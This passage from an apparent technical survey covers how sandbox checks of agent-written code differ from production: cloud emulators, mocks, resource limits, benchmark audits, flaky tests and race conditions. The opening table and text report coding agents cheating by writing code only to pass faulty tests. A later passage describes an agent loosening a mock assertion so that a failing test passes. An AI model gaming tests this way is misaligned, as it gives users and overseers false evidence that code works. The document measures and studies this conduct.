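| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
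| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Under the stricter prompt, agents were supposed to stop if a test was wrong rather than write code just to pass it. This nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the competition problems, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time, down from more than 85%. The prompt did little to reduce cheating on real projects. The option to stop, which ended the run as soon as the agent flagged an error in the task, worked much better for the two OpenAI models than for Claude Opus 4.1. It reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly, so it seems worth including in most repair loops. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all the models from 33% to 38% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and the average pass rate from 80% to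 83% on the ordinary ones.

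## Comparisons of imitated services with real ones

Hidden tests and independent reruns can catch an agent that games its checks, but they still run in a sandbox, so they can't reveal that the sandbox behaves differently from production. In the invoice example, such a difference is most likely in the billing service, which a mock or an emulator replaces during the check. A team can measure how closely the replacement matches the real service by comparing the two.

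### Sending the same calls to both

*Differential testing* means sending the same calls to two systems and comparing what they do. To check a billing emulator, a tester might create an invoice, fetch it, delete it and try to fetch it again, once on the emulator and once on the real service. After each call, the tester compares the status codes (such as 200 for success and 404 for "not found"), the contents of the replies and any error messages. The tester doesn't have to work out the correct replies, because the real service supplies them. Even a reply caused by a bug in the real service counts as correct, since the same bug will affect the code in production. The two systems can give identical replies but store different data, so a careful tester compares the stored data too.

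Two runs will produce different identifiers and timestamps, so the tester has to mask these meaningless differences without hiding real ones. Fagbola (2026), in *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform*, used differential testing to compare two versions of a banking platform, ignoring identifiers and timestamps but requiring amounts, balances and statuses to match exactly. Fagbola also planted 16 faults to see which ones the new version's own checks would catch, and these runs happened to show how well the masking worked. Two of the faults had no visible effect, and the comparison correctly reported no differences across 1,155 requests. With three others, it found 13 replies whose contents had changed even though their status codes had not.

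A tester also has to decide how closely the replies must agree. *MIRAGE* (2026), in which a language model imitates a missing service, uses two standards. The looser one requires matching status codes and the same field names, types and nesting. The stricter one also checks the values. If a real billing service gives amounts in cents and the imitation gives them in euros, every reply can meet the looser standard while every total is wrong by a factor of 100. According to *MIRAGE*, meeting the looser standard certifies that the calling code follows the same path through its logic. That seems too generous, because code often branches on a value, such as whether an invoice is a refund.

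### Two emulators compared with the real clouds

In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues (2025) applied differential testing to two widely used emulators. Azurite is Microsoft's emulator of its Azure storage services, and LocalStack is another company's emulator of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The five services in the study offer 255 operations, which are single requests such as "copy this file".

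The team wrote a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of varied calls. It started from ordinary values and varied them within the limits given in each service's published specification. It also determined which calls had to come first, such as creating a file before deleting it. The fuzzer made its calls through the cloud providers' own software libraries, as most developers do, because these libraries block some invalid requests before they reach a server. The team ran it for more than ten hours on each emulator, until it stopped finding new differences, then reproduced each difference and traced its cause.

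| Service | Emulator | Operations | Behaved differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Blob (files) | Azurite | 72 | 31 (43%) |
| Azure Table (simple records) | Azurite | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| Azure Queue (messages) | Azurite | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| Amazon S3 (files) | LocalStack | 97 | 33 (34%) |
| Amazon DynamoDB (database) | LocalStack | 53 | 27 (51%) |
| All five | | 255 | 94 (37%) |

The emulators' own lists of supported features were a poor guide to which operations differed from the real services. Their developers had certified 37 of the 94 differing operations as fully supported. LocalStack uses five kinds of test to certify an operation, and 22 of its 60 differing operations had passed all five.

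An operation counted as different if any of the fuzzer's calls exposed a difference, so the share of calls that behave differently may be far below 37%. But the share of operations that differ could be above 37%, since a better fuzzer might find more differences and the team did not study speed or network failures.

The team found 98 differences in these 94 operations and sorted them by their effect on a developer:

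| Effect | Differences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code passes on the emulator | 35 | Azurite accepts an upload with a malformed source address, which Azure rejects |
| Sound code fails on the emulator | 45 | LocalStack doesn't recognise a request to back up a database, which AWS carries out |
| The emulator's error message misleads | 18 | For an invalid file name, S3 identifies the problem, but LocalStack reports an internal error |

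Misleading errors could be a particular problem for a repair loop, because the error message may be the model's only information about the failure. An internal error suggests that the server is broken, so the model might add retries instead of correcting the file name. The providers' libraries can also retry needlessly. Azurite returns a server-fault code for some calls it doesn't support, and Microsoft's library then retries the call four times without success.

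Seven of the differences did not appear in the replies, so a test that checks only the reply would miss them. For example, when a program sends a request to restore deleted storage, Azure and Azurite both report success, but Azure restores the old files while Azurite creates an empty space with the same name.

### Tests that passed only on the emulator

Mazhar and colleagues also ran the existing tests of ten established open-source projects on both the emulators and the real clouds. Of the 893 tests that used a cloud service, 100 (11%) gave different results. Of these, 96 passed on the emulator but failed in the cloud, and the other four failed on the emulator but passed in the cloud.

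All 100 tests that gave different results on the emulator and the real service came from five of the projects, and 88 came from two. These were 79 of the 101 tests in DurableTask, a Microsoft library for long-running workflows, and all nine in Alpakka, which works with message queues. In the other eight projects, 12 of 783 tests (1.5%) gave different results. Most of these teams would therefore lose little by testing on an emulator, but for two of them, passing on the emulator was almost no evidence that a test would pass on the real service. A team can find out which group it belongs to by running its tests on the real service once.

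The effect depends on which operations a project uses and how. The projects' tests used only 43 of Azure's 105 operations, and 12 of those 43 behaved differently on Azurite. Correcting the seven most heavily used of these 12 would have removed 75 of DurableTask's 79 changed results. In the five affected projects, 339 tests called at least one differing operation, but 239 of them gave the same result on both systems, mostly because they didn't use the values that expose the difference.

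False alarms were the most common kind of difference in the fuzzer's results, but the projects' tests produced only four. Two came from tests that required an exact error message, one from a test that depended on the order in which calls finished, and one from a stress test that used up LocalStack's network connections. False alarms were probably rare in these tests because nine of the ten projects already ran their automated tests on emulators. Developers would have rewritten or dropped a sound test that failed there, but they would have had no reason to look at a test that wrongly passed. An agent writing new code doesn't benefit from this clean-up, so it will probably meet more false alarms.

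One of DurableTask's tests, `CreateTaskHub`, shows how a wrong pass can happen. It involves an Azure *storage container*, which is a named place for files and has nothing to do with the containers that sandboxes run in. The test re-creates a storage container that the program has deleted. A simplified Python version of those steps would be:

```python
def reset_reports(storage):
    storage.delete_container("reports")
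    storage.create_container("reports")
```

Azurite finishes deleting the storage container before the first call returns, so the name is free and the second call succeeds. Azure accepts the delete request but deletes the container later, with no guarantee of when it will finish. If the second call arrives before then, Azure rejects it with a message to try again later.

A repair loop that uses Azurite would never fix this function, because the error would never occur in Azurite. Even if the model added code to wait and retry, the loop could not test that code, because Azurite never sends the rejection that would trigger it. A developer who knows about the delay could test it with a mock scripted to reject the first attempt and accept the second. A single run on Azure might not reveal the fault either, because the deletion sometimes finishes in time.

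Some of the 96 failures may affect only the tests. A test suite often deletes its data and immediately starts again under the same name, which a live program may rarely do. Mazhar and colleagues counted changed test results, not faults that users encountered, so their 11% is not an estimate of the disagreement in the transfer bound, which is a share of live requests.

### Why the emulators differ

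Emulator developers usually work from the service's published specification and may generate part of the emulator from it automatically. A major cloud provider told Mazhar and colleagues that the engineers who build the emulators often did not build the services. The researchers traced 32 of the 98 differences to incomplete specifications, 21 to behaviour that the specifications don't cover at all, and 45 to defects in the software.

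The Azure Blob specification, for example, limits the permitted values for only 63 of 107 parameters. A program can temporarily lock a file by taking out a lease on it. Azure requires the lease's identifier to have a standard format, but the specification omits this rule, so the Azurite emulator accepts any text.

Other rules appear only in the written documentation, where a program that generates code from the specification can't use them. For instance, the real clouds require authorisation for private data and sensitive settings, but the emulators often accept such requests without it. Code that never logs in can therefore pass on such an emulator, which is especially relevant to sandboxes that remove the user's passwords and keys, as OpenAI's does for Codex.

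The specification doesn't cover some behaviour, such as the delay in deleting a storage container or the response to a request for something that doesn't exist. For example, when a program requests a certain S3 setting that nobody has configured, LocalStack reports success and returns an empty setting, while the real service returns a "not found" error. Code that expects the empty setting could crash in production.

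Most of the defects were features missing from the emulators. These caused about three quarters of the DynamoDB differences, mostly as false alarms, which a developer at least notices. The team also found ten bugs in the emulators and two in the real services. One of those two was in Azure, where a request for an extremely long lease caused an internal error, while Azurite correctly returned an out-of-range error.

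The emulators' developers had fixed five of the ten bugs by the time the study appeared, and both products have probably changed since, so the percentages are out of date. The causes of the differences are harder to remove, because emulator developers can only follow changes to the real service after they happen, and copying Azure's slow deletions would make an emulator less convenient for quick tests. Developers of two of the ten projects said they always run tests on the real cloud if they involve operations that behave differently in the emulator, and Mazhar and colleagues built a tool called ET that automatically chooses which tests to run there.

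### Mocks written by agents

An emulator's developers at least try to follow the service's specification. When an agent writes both the invoice function and a mock of the billing service, any misunderstanding it has of the service will probably end up in both, and the test will pass.

Coding agents seem to write a lot of mocks. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Agents changed tests more often than human developers did and were more likely to add mocks to them. The extra mocks weren't necessarily mistakes, because an agent in an offline sandbox often has no alternative. Hora and colleagues left the question of quality to later work.

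*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of such mocks. In one example, a function charges a card through a bank's service, making up to three attempts if the bank doesn't answer in time. The test replaces the bank with a mock. A *stub* scripts the mock's replies, so that the first call times out and the second succeeds. A *mock assertion* then checks how the function used the bank, here that it called the bank exactly twice. A faulty version of the function makes a third call after the second succeeds, which could charge the customer twice. It still returns the right result, so only the mock assertion catches the fault.

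The MockBench benchmark has 165 tasks based on real Java and Python projects. For each task, the researchers removed the mocks, stubs and mock assertions from a human-written test and had a model write new ones. They checked whether the new test passed on the correct code and how closely its parts matched the originals. They also planted faults, such as a repeated call or a wrong argument, and counted how many the new test caught.

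Six models each wrote their answer in one go. Three coding agents, all using DeepSeek-v4-pro, could run the tests and revise their work for up to five minutes. DeepSeek-v4-pro was also one of the six models, so the clearest comparison is between that model alone and the same model inside the agents:

| Measure | Model alone | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Java tests that passed | 44.1% | 71.2–88.7% |
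| Python tests that passed | 86.5% | 79.2–96.0% |
| Planted faults caught, Java | 68.9% | 60.0–70.7% |
| Planted faults caught, Python | 97.5% | 69.9–89.8% |

Execution feedback helped a lot in Java, where a wrong type or method name can stop a test from compiling. In Python, the agents' tests passed 86% of the time on average, about the same as the model's. Most of the remaining failures happened because the agents ran out of time, and the average rose to 91% when they had ten minutes instead of five.

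The agents passed more tests, but their mocks were no better. Ning and colleagues scored how closely the stubs' replies matched the originals. In Python, the model alone scored 64% and the agents averaged 49%. Giving the agents ten minutes did not improve their scores for stubs or mock assertions in either language. The comparison is less clear in Java because the researchers scored only tests that passed, and the model alone passed far fewer, which were probably the easier ones.

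A task from Zipkin, a tool that traces requests across services, shows how fixing a failing test can weaken it. The original test required exactly two calls to a function that looks up a version number. The agent Claude Code first wrote a check for exactly one call, and when that failed, it changed the check to "at least once". The test then passed, but it would also have passed if the code had made ten calls. Among generated tests that passed but differed from the originals, the most common errors were in mock assertions for agents and in stubs for models working alone.

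Stubs can also make a test too easy. In a task from TqSdk, a Python library for financial trading, the original stub returned a realistic series of numbers with some missing, while an agent's stub returned a series of ones. The test still passed because it checked only the length of the result, but the code no longer had to handle missing numbers.

MockBench compares new mocks with human-written ones, not with the real services. A new mock could therefore differ from the human-written one and be just as useful, or match it and repeat a mistake about the service. The planted faults are stronger evidence because they show which errors a test would miss. The researchers also deleted the source code of the replaced components before the agents started, to imitate cases where it isn't available. An agent that can read this code may write more accurate mocks.

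Another option is to record the real service's replies and play them back in the test. These replies are accurate for the recorded calls, but the service has to be available at least once to record them. According to earlier research that Ning and colleagues cite, 83% of tests that use mocks do so because the real component is unavailable, unreliable or hard to set up. Developers who want to check a mock against the real service therefore often lack easy access to it.

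### What an imitation of AWS leaves out

Fagbola built a much more complete imitation. The banking platform normally runs on AWS as nine services, and a new version combines them into three programs. To compare the versions, Fagbola ran both on one machine with the platform's real code and database software. The program moto imitated AWS's message queues, file storage and store of passwords and keys. The web server nginx replaced the load balancer, which directs each request to the right service.

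Even so, the imitation left out the network between the services, the delays of the AWS services, the isolation that separate machines provide, and *throttling*, in which a service limits how many requests it accepts in a given time. Code that sends too many requests, or gives up too soon on a slow reply, could therefore pass every test there and fail on AWS. Both versions ran on the same imitation, so their agreement does not show how closely it matched AWS.

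Such an imitation can produce a false alarm. Fagbola sent requests to 231 addresses as five kinds of user, and the two versions agreed on all but one address, `/api/v1/accounts`, where the nine-service version rejected every user. Its nginx rule required a slash at the end of the address, so nginx redirected the request, and the user's login token was lost in the redirect. AWS's load balancer would have forwarded the request unchanged. The accounts service gave the same reply as the new version when Fagbola called it directly as an administrator. An agent that relied on this sandbox might have tried to fix a working service.

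Testers can deliberately introduce some of the faults that imitated services lack. Fagbola froze the imitated AWS services for 45 seconds and attempted eight transfers between accounts. None succeeded during the freeze. One waited until the client gave up after two minutes, another failed after about 30 seconds, and the platform rejected the other six because a stuck transfer had locked the accounts. One transfer that was reported as failed did go through, so a client that sent it again might have moved the money twice. The platform's health checks showed no problem throughout. All five repetitions on each version gave the same result. Tests against an imitation that always answers promptly would have missed these failures.

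For experiments like this, an imitation can be more useful than the real cloud. *Characterizing and Fixing Silent Data Loss in Spark-on-AWS-Lambda with Open Table Formats* (2026) describes tests that stop data-processing jobs partway through. The tests used LocalStack because network delays on AWS would have made the timing unpredictable, and because they could be repeated without risk to production data. But testers have to think of a failure before they can simulate it. Fagbola's freeze shows what the platform does when AWS stops responding for 45 seconds, but not how often AWS does so or what other failures the platform will encounter.

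## How machines, dependencies and time change the result

Even if the sandbox imitated the billing service perfectly, the invoice function could pass there and fail in production because the two run on different machines. The production server may have less memory, a different type of processor, an older version of a library or a clock set to another time zone.

### Restrictions that create differences

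Some of these differences are deliberate. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for building agents from small language models. Its default sandbox has no network, a read-only file system, 256 MB of memory, a limit of 100 processes and none of the special privileges that Linux can grant a program. A correct invoice function would fail there if it saved its totals to a file or loaded a few hundred megabytes of invoices, though both are ordinary on a server.

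The sandbox in *AgentForge* (2026) also has no network, and it allows 512 MB of memory, half a processor and 64 processes. It counts a run as successful only if the program writes nothing to its error stream and its normal output doesn't contain "FAILED" or "ERROR". Many working programs write harmless warnings to the error stream, such as a notice that a library will soon remove a function, and this rule counts those runs as failures.

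*CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a less restrictive sandbox. Code can download packages during setup but then loses network access, as in Codex's cloud container. Any files it writes go to memory instead of the disk. This setup avoids many false alarms. But the files don't carry over to the next run, so a function that adds the same invoices to its saved totals every time it runs would look correct.

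### How each difference misleads

Most machine-level differences can cause a sandbox to pass code that fails in production or reject code that works there. In the table, a *system call* is a program's request to the kernel, x86 and Arm are the two main processor families, and the *locale* is the regional setting that controls how a program reads and writes numbers and dates.

| Difference | How faulty code can pass | How sound code can fail |
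|---|---|---|
| Memory | A year of invoices fits in the sandbox but not on the server | The sandbox kills a function that would fit on the server |
| Processor time | On one core, two threads rarely interfere with each other | A slow sandbox exceeds a test's time limit |
| Kernel and system calls | The server's older kernel rejects a call that the sandbox accepts | gVisor lacks a call that ordinary Linux supports |
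| Processor type | The code relies on x86 behaviour that Arm doesn't share | A test demands the exact last digit that another processor computes |
| File system | macOS normally treats `Rates.csv` and `rates.csv` as one file, but Linux doesn't | The function writes to a read-only folder |
| Network | A nearby mock never replies late | The sandbox blocks the exchange-rate service |
| Permissions | The code runs as administrator only in the sandbox | The sandbox withholds a privilege that production grants |
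| Configuration | Nobody has added a required setting to production | The required setting exists only in production |
| Package versions | The server has an older library than the sandbox | A fresh installation fetches a new release that breaks a test |
| Clock | The sandbox's time zone puts a late-night invoice in the right month, but the server's doesn't | A test relies on a certificate that has since expired |
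| Locale | The sandbox reads "1,234" as a thousand-odd, but a German server reads it as just over one | A test expects "1,234.50" and the sandbox writes "1.234,50" |

### Memory peaks and hard limits

The software that runs containers has separate settings for how much memory it reserves for a container (the *guaranteed allocation*) and the amount at which the container is killed (the *hard limit*). If both are 2 GB, Linux will kill a program that normally needs 1.9 GB when it briefly needs 2.1 GB, even if the host has plenty of free memory. With the same guarantee and a hard limit of 6 GB, the program would keep running. Linux kills the program before it can print an explanation, so a repair loop may receive almost no useful feedback and start rewriting correct code.

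Anthropic encountered this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Each task runs in its own container and has a recommended amount of processor and memory. Anthropic guaranteed each container these amounts and also set them as the hard limit, and container errors ended as many as 6% of tasks, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The official leaderboard used a provider that let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amounts.

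In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment that used the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict limits to no limits.

| Hard limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the noise |
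| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra memory, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes. This barely affected the success rate because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. When Anthropic removed the limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4. Even if every run that avoided an error had succeeded, those runs would account for less than half of the rise. Anthropic's explanation is that agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries. On a task called `bn-fit-modify`, some models begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

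A gap of six points can also arise by chance if each score comes from a single run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that across 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Anthropic's gap was statistically significant, but someone comparing two published scores usually can't tell whether the difference comes from the model, the machine or chance. The effect of memory also depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

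For benchmarks, Anthropic recommends a hard limit far enough above the guaranteed allocation to allow for brief peaks, but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. A sandbox that checks code for a particular user should instead have a limit close to the one in production. If the invoice service will run with 512 MB, a sandbox with more memory will pass functions that run out of memory and are killed in production.

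### An audit of Terminal-Bench

Buchanan, Linderman and Re reported several other problems with the benchmark in an audit they presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. *Benchmarks as Software*, the full account by Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), lists defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had more than one. The instructions and the tests disagreed in 16 tasks, as they often did in SWE-bench. Twelve tasks broke because something outside them changed, and eight had faulty environments or too few resources.

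Task writers based the time and memory limits on their own use, and some limits were too tight even for the known correct solution. The repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, allows that solution and its tests at least 1.5 times the time and memory they need.

More processors can make a memory shortage worse. The task `caffe-cifar-10` involves building a machine-learning library, and the build may run out of memory if it uses every visible processor core. The AI company Z.ai had fixed this in an earlier audit by reducing the number of visible cores. According to Z.ai, its environment repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

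A broken environment can also produce false passes. In the task `overfull-hbox`, a faulty build left the tests without a correct answer to compare against, so they accepted outputs that the repaired tests reject. The pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

The repairs raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking. Most of the change in scores had little to do with machines. Five tasks whose tests had been rejecting valid solutions accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks, although two of the five also received larger resource limits.

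Time limits also had a large effect. More than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 ran out of time. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, so it was mostly due to Terminus-2 being slower.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose settings that didn't affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them for unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Users can now tell from the version number whether a change requires rerunning the agents, as new resource limits do, or only regrading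 their old work, as corrected tests do.

### Dependencies that change

The 12 tasks that broke after release are examples of *dependency drift*, in which the code stays the same but the packages, web pages or services it relies on change. Suppose the invoice function's setup installs the newest version of a date library. If next month's release renames a function the code calls, the code will fail a test it used to pass. Buchanan and colleagues found that every case of drift on Terminal-Bench had broken the task's known correct solution, so rerunning that solution regularly is a simple way to detect drift.

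Developers can prevent much of this by pinning each package, which means naming the exact version to install. Pinning doesn't prevent failed downloads. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from a model developer, describes tasks that fail when many sandboxes start at once because package sites limit downloads. Its team added retries and updated outdated versions. Pinning also has a drawback when checking code for production, because a sandbox with last year's versions may give the same result every time while the live system changes.

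Storing packages inside the sandbox avoids downloading them, but only works if the sandbox has the right ones. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) took 11 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in which the human-written reference patch changes the version of a package for the Go programming language. They built an offline store of the packages that the reference patch needs. The reference patch passed on all 11 tasks, but of the 15 agent-written patches that had passed with a network, six failed. All six passed once the store included the packages they needed. On one task, patches from three models had each added a version of the same package that the store lacked.

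The team chose these tasks to expose the problem, so six in 15 is not a typical rate. In a more ordinary sample, switching off the network caused no failures among 59 accepted Go patches. By the 3/*n* rule, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Ding and colleagues also reran 1,929 recorded evaluations of a self-improving agent on SWE-bench Verified. Cutting the processor from four cores to a quarter of a core changed two verdicts. Using rebuilt container images changed 16, or 0.83%. Nine verdicts differed from the original record because the tests fetch a web address and the rerun was offline. Another seven, all on one Django task, differed on the first machine but not on a second, and the team could not identify why. So for established Python projects like these, the machine seldom changes the result, even when the processor is very slow.

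### Moving to another processor

Moving software to a different type of processor usually requires more changes to the files around the code than to the code itself. Google is adapting its software to run on Arm as well as x86 servers, and Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, used a Gemini model to classify 38,156 of the resulting commits. About 84% concerned build and release files, and only 1% changed the program code. Another 276 commits changed what tests check or the data they use, and 1,303 changed which tests run on Arm or under what limits. Some tests had failed only because they required two decimal numbers to match exactly.

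Other failures came from real bugs that did not show up on x86. Suppose one thread writes a monthly total and then sets a flag to show that the total is ready. On x86, other threads see the two writes in that order, but on Arm, another thread may see the flag first and read the old total. Only 12 commits dealt with problems of this kind, but a sandbox with an x86 processor could miss them no matter how many times it ran the test.

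### Flaky tests and what reruns can tell

A *flaky test* passes on some runs and fails on others although the code hasn't changed. One test in the Python library cvbase starts a timer, waits a second and requires the timer to be accurate to within 10 milliseconds. In *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026) ran this test 100 times on a machine with no competing programs, and it always passed. When they made other programs compete for processor time and memory, it failed in six of 100 runs.

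Tight resource limits make many flaky tests fail more often. Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, ran the tests of 52 projects 300 times under each of 16 combinations of processor, memory, disk and network limits. They found 608 flaky tests, and for 283 of them (46.5%) the failure rate depended significantly on the resources. One test failed twice in 300 runs with four processors and 80 times with a tenth of a processor. Processor limits had the most effect in Java and JavaScript, while memory limits had the most effect in Python, mainly because of one project. Resource-related failures were more likely with less than one processor core and less than 1 GB of memory, and AgentForge's sandbox is in that range. The 46.5% is a share of flaky tests, not of all tests, so it is compatible with the tiny effect Ding and colleagues saw across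 all their evaluations.

Agents may also write more flaky tests than people do. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic scan flagged agents' tests as possibly flaky about 1.4 times as often as human ones, mostly because they used random values or files carelessly. A flagged test isn't necessarily flaky.

Rerunning a test can show that it is flaky, but rare failures take many reruns to find. If a test fails on average once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 reruns give a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure, and 10,000 give a 63% chance. Like the 3/*n* rule, these figures assume independent runs. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) reports running each test 10,000 times per release and warns that runs on one cluster may reveal less than such figures suggest, because they share the cluster's load and stored files.

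Moving to another machine adds more uncertainty. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) covered 876,186 tests and estimated that it takes about 170 reruns to be 95% confident that a passing test isn't flaky. Leal, Silva and Teixeira ran 137 tests that this study had identified as flaky 200 times each on their own machine, with half of those runs under stress. Only 62 tests gave results that varied between runs, while 61 passed every time. They ran each test alone rather than with the rest of its suite, which may explain part of the difference. But a test that looks stable after hundreds of runs in one sandbox can evidently still be flaky elsewhere.

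If unchanged code fails and then passes in a repair loop, the problem is intermittent, but the fault could lie in the test, the machine or the code. Many test frameworks can rerun a failed test several times and report a failure only if every attempt fails. If the invoice function has a real bug that appears in 30% of runs, it will pass at least one of three attempts 97% of the time. Requiring three passes in a row would accept it only 34% of the time, but would accept correct code just as rarely if its test were flaky at the same rate. It makes sense to find out whether the code or the test is at fault before relaxing the pass requirement.

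### Physical and virtual phones

Careful design can remove many machine-level differences. ByteDance tests its video app Douyin on thousands of Android phones. *Virtual Device Farms for Mobile App Testing at Scale* (Lin, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual copy of each of 5,918 phones. The copies ran on Arm servers, because the phones have Arm processors, and matched each phone's cores, memory, screen and network type. The researchers ran automated tests of ten apps on the real and virtual phones for three months. Of the failures on real phones, 92.4% also occurred on the virtual ones, and 1.8% of the failures on virtual phones were false alarms.

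Differences in specialised hardware mattered little, because apps rarely use it directly. Nearly half of the missed failures came from system services that phone makers added to Android, and many others came from faulty drivers, the software that operates the hardware. The most common missed failure was a clock bug. Android stored the number of milliseconds since the phone started in a variable that was too small, and the number overflowed after about 25 days. The bug caused a crash only if one of the makers' services started after that point, and the virtual phones had no such service. Even with such a service, a sandbox that starts afresh for every check would not run long enough to trigger the crash.

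Most of the false alarms came from graphics, because the servers interpreted some image formats differently from Android. The team added Android's versions of these formats. Some makers' phones also kill background apps without warning, which made certain failures up to 1,025 times as frequent on real phones, so the team copied that behavior. It also reported bugs to the phone and chip makers, who adopted 63% of its suggested fixes.

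After these changes, the virtual phones reproduced 94.7% of the real phones' failures, and false alarms fell to 0.9%. Some of the improvement came from fixing the real phones. On models that received the makers' patches, the share of failures reproduced rose from 92.3% to 97.6%. Most developers can't change production to match their sandbox in this way.

The virtual phones still missed 5.3% of failures, mostly because the team could not copy the phone makers' private services and drivers. Some false alarms also remained, mainly because crashes could corrupt the virtual disks. The tests checked only for crashes, errors and freezes, so these figures don't cover wrong results on the screen, speed or battery use. ByteDance now tests every change on virtual phones first, but still runs each release on real phones before users get it.

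## Tasks that are hard to check in a sandbox

ByteDance's virtual phones worked well partly because the tests looked for crashes, and a crash is easy to check for. Nobody disputes that it is a fault, it usually appears during the test, and restarting the virtual phone undoes any damage. In general, a sandbox check is most useful when five conditions hold:

1. Someone can state the right result precisely enough to check it.
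2. The result shows soon after the code runs.
3. Running the code again gives the same result.
4. The tester can undo whatever the run did.
5. The sandbox can reproduce the parts of production that affect the code.

The function that turns a list of invoices into monthly totals meets all five. Many other tasks fail at least one.

| Task | Conditions that usually fail | Checks that still help |
|---|---|---|
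| Concurrent and distributed code | Repeatable run, reproducible surroundings | Controlled scheduling, stress tests |
| Performance at scale | Reproducible surroundings | Counting database work, realistic data volumes |
| Data migrations and infrastructure changes | Undoable effects, reproducible surroundings | Rehearsal on a copy of live data |
| Security patches | Statable result | Working exploits, expert review |
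| Embedded software | Reproducible surroundings, undoable effects | Real controllers attached to simulated machines |
| Interfaces, maintainability, open-ended requests | Statable result, quick result | Human review |

The fourth condition differs from the rest because a check can be accurate even if production can't undo the code's effects. But a false pass then does much more harm.

### Concurrency and distributed systems

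A *race condition* is a fault that appears only when processes happen to run in a particular order. Suppose a customer has paid €100 of an invoice, and two processes record further payments of €50 and €30 at the same moment. Each process reads the stored total, adds its payment and writes the result back.

| Step | Process A | Process B | Stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 100 | | 100 |
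| 2 | | Reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | Writes 150 | | 150 |
| 4 | | Writes 130 | 130 |

The total should be 180, but A's payment has vanished. Neither process crashed, and each would have worked correctly alone.

If two processes each take a millisecond between reading and writing, and both start at random moments within the same second, they have about a 0.2% chance of overlapping. A test that runs them one after the other will never show the fault. A test that starts them at random moments within the same second needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service that handles a million such pairs a day would lose about 2,000 payments a day.

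Testers can improve these odds with a scheduler that decides which *thread* runs next. (A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program.) *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (2012) gives the guarantee for a well-known randomised scheduler called PCT. In a program with *t* threads and *k* steps, PCT triggers a given bug in one run with a probability of at least

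1 / (*t* × *k*^(*d* − 1))

where *d* is the number of ordering requirements that the bug has. The lost payment has two, since A must read before B writes and B must read before A writes. With two threads and 1,000 steps, the chance is at least 1 in 2,000, so about 6,000 runs are enough to be 95% sure of triggering it. A bug with three ordering requirements could take six million runs. These are worst cases, and many bugs turn up much sooner.

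*REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) describes a real bug in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, that occurs only when several ordering requirements are met. The engine keeps a list of compiled code blocks and a flag that records whether the list is empty. It checks that memory accesses are within bounds only when the flag is on, meaning the list has blocks in it. The bug occurs when one thread removes the last block but, before it turns the flag off, a second thread adds a block and turns the flag on. The first thread then turns the flag off, so the next out-of-bounds access skips the check and crashes the program. The second thread can cause this only during a single statement, just after the list becomes empty. Mozilla's developers have since fixed the bug.

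The same researchers gave several tools five hours on each of 75 programs containing a total of 1,500 planted bugs. Purely random scheduling found 439 and levelled off after about an hour. The best conventional tool found 731, and REINS found 769. REINS uses a Claude model to read the code and guess which order of events would cause a failure, then has the scheduler try that order. Some of the remaining bugs needed input data that the tests didn't supply, so no scheduler could have found them. REINS also detects only visible failures such as crashes, hangs and failed assertions, so it would miss the lost payment unless a test checked the total.

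Repeating a test can be nearly useless for reproducing bugs that involve several processes. In *SysPro* (2026), two hours of random runs reproduced none of 19 known bugs of this kind, while a tool that worked from the bug reports reproduced 18.

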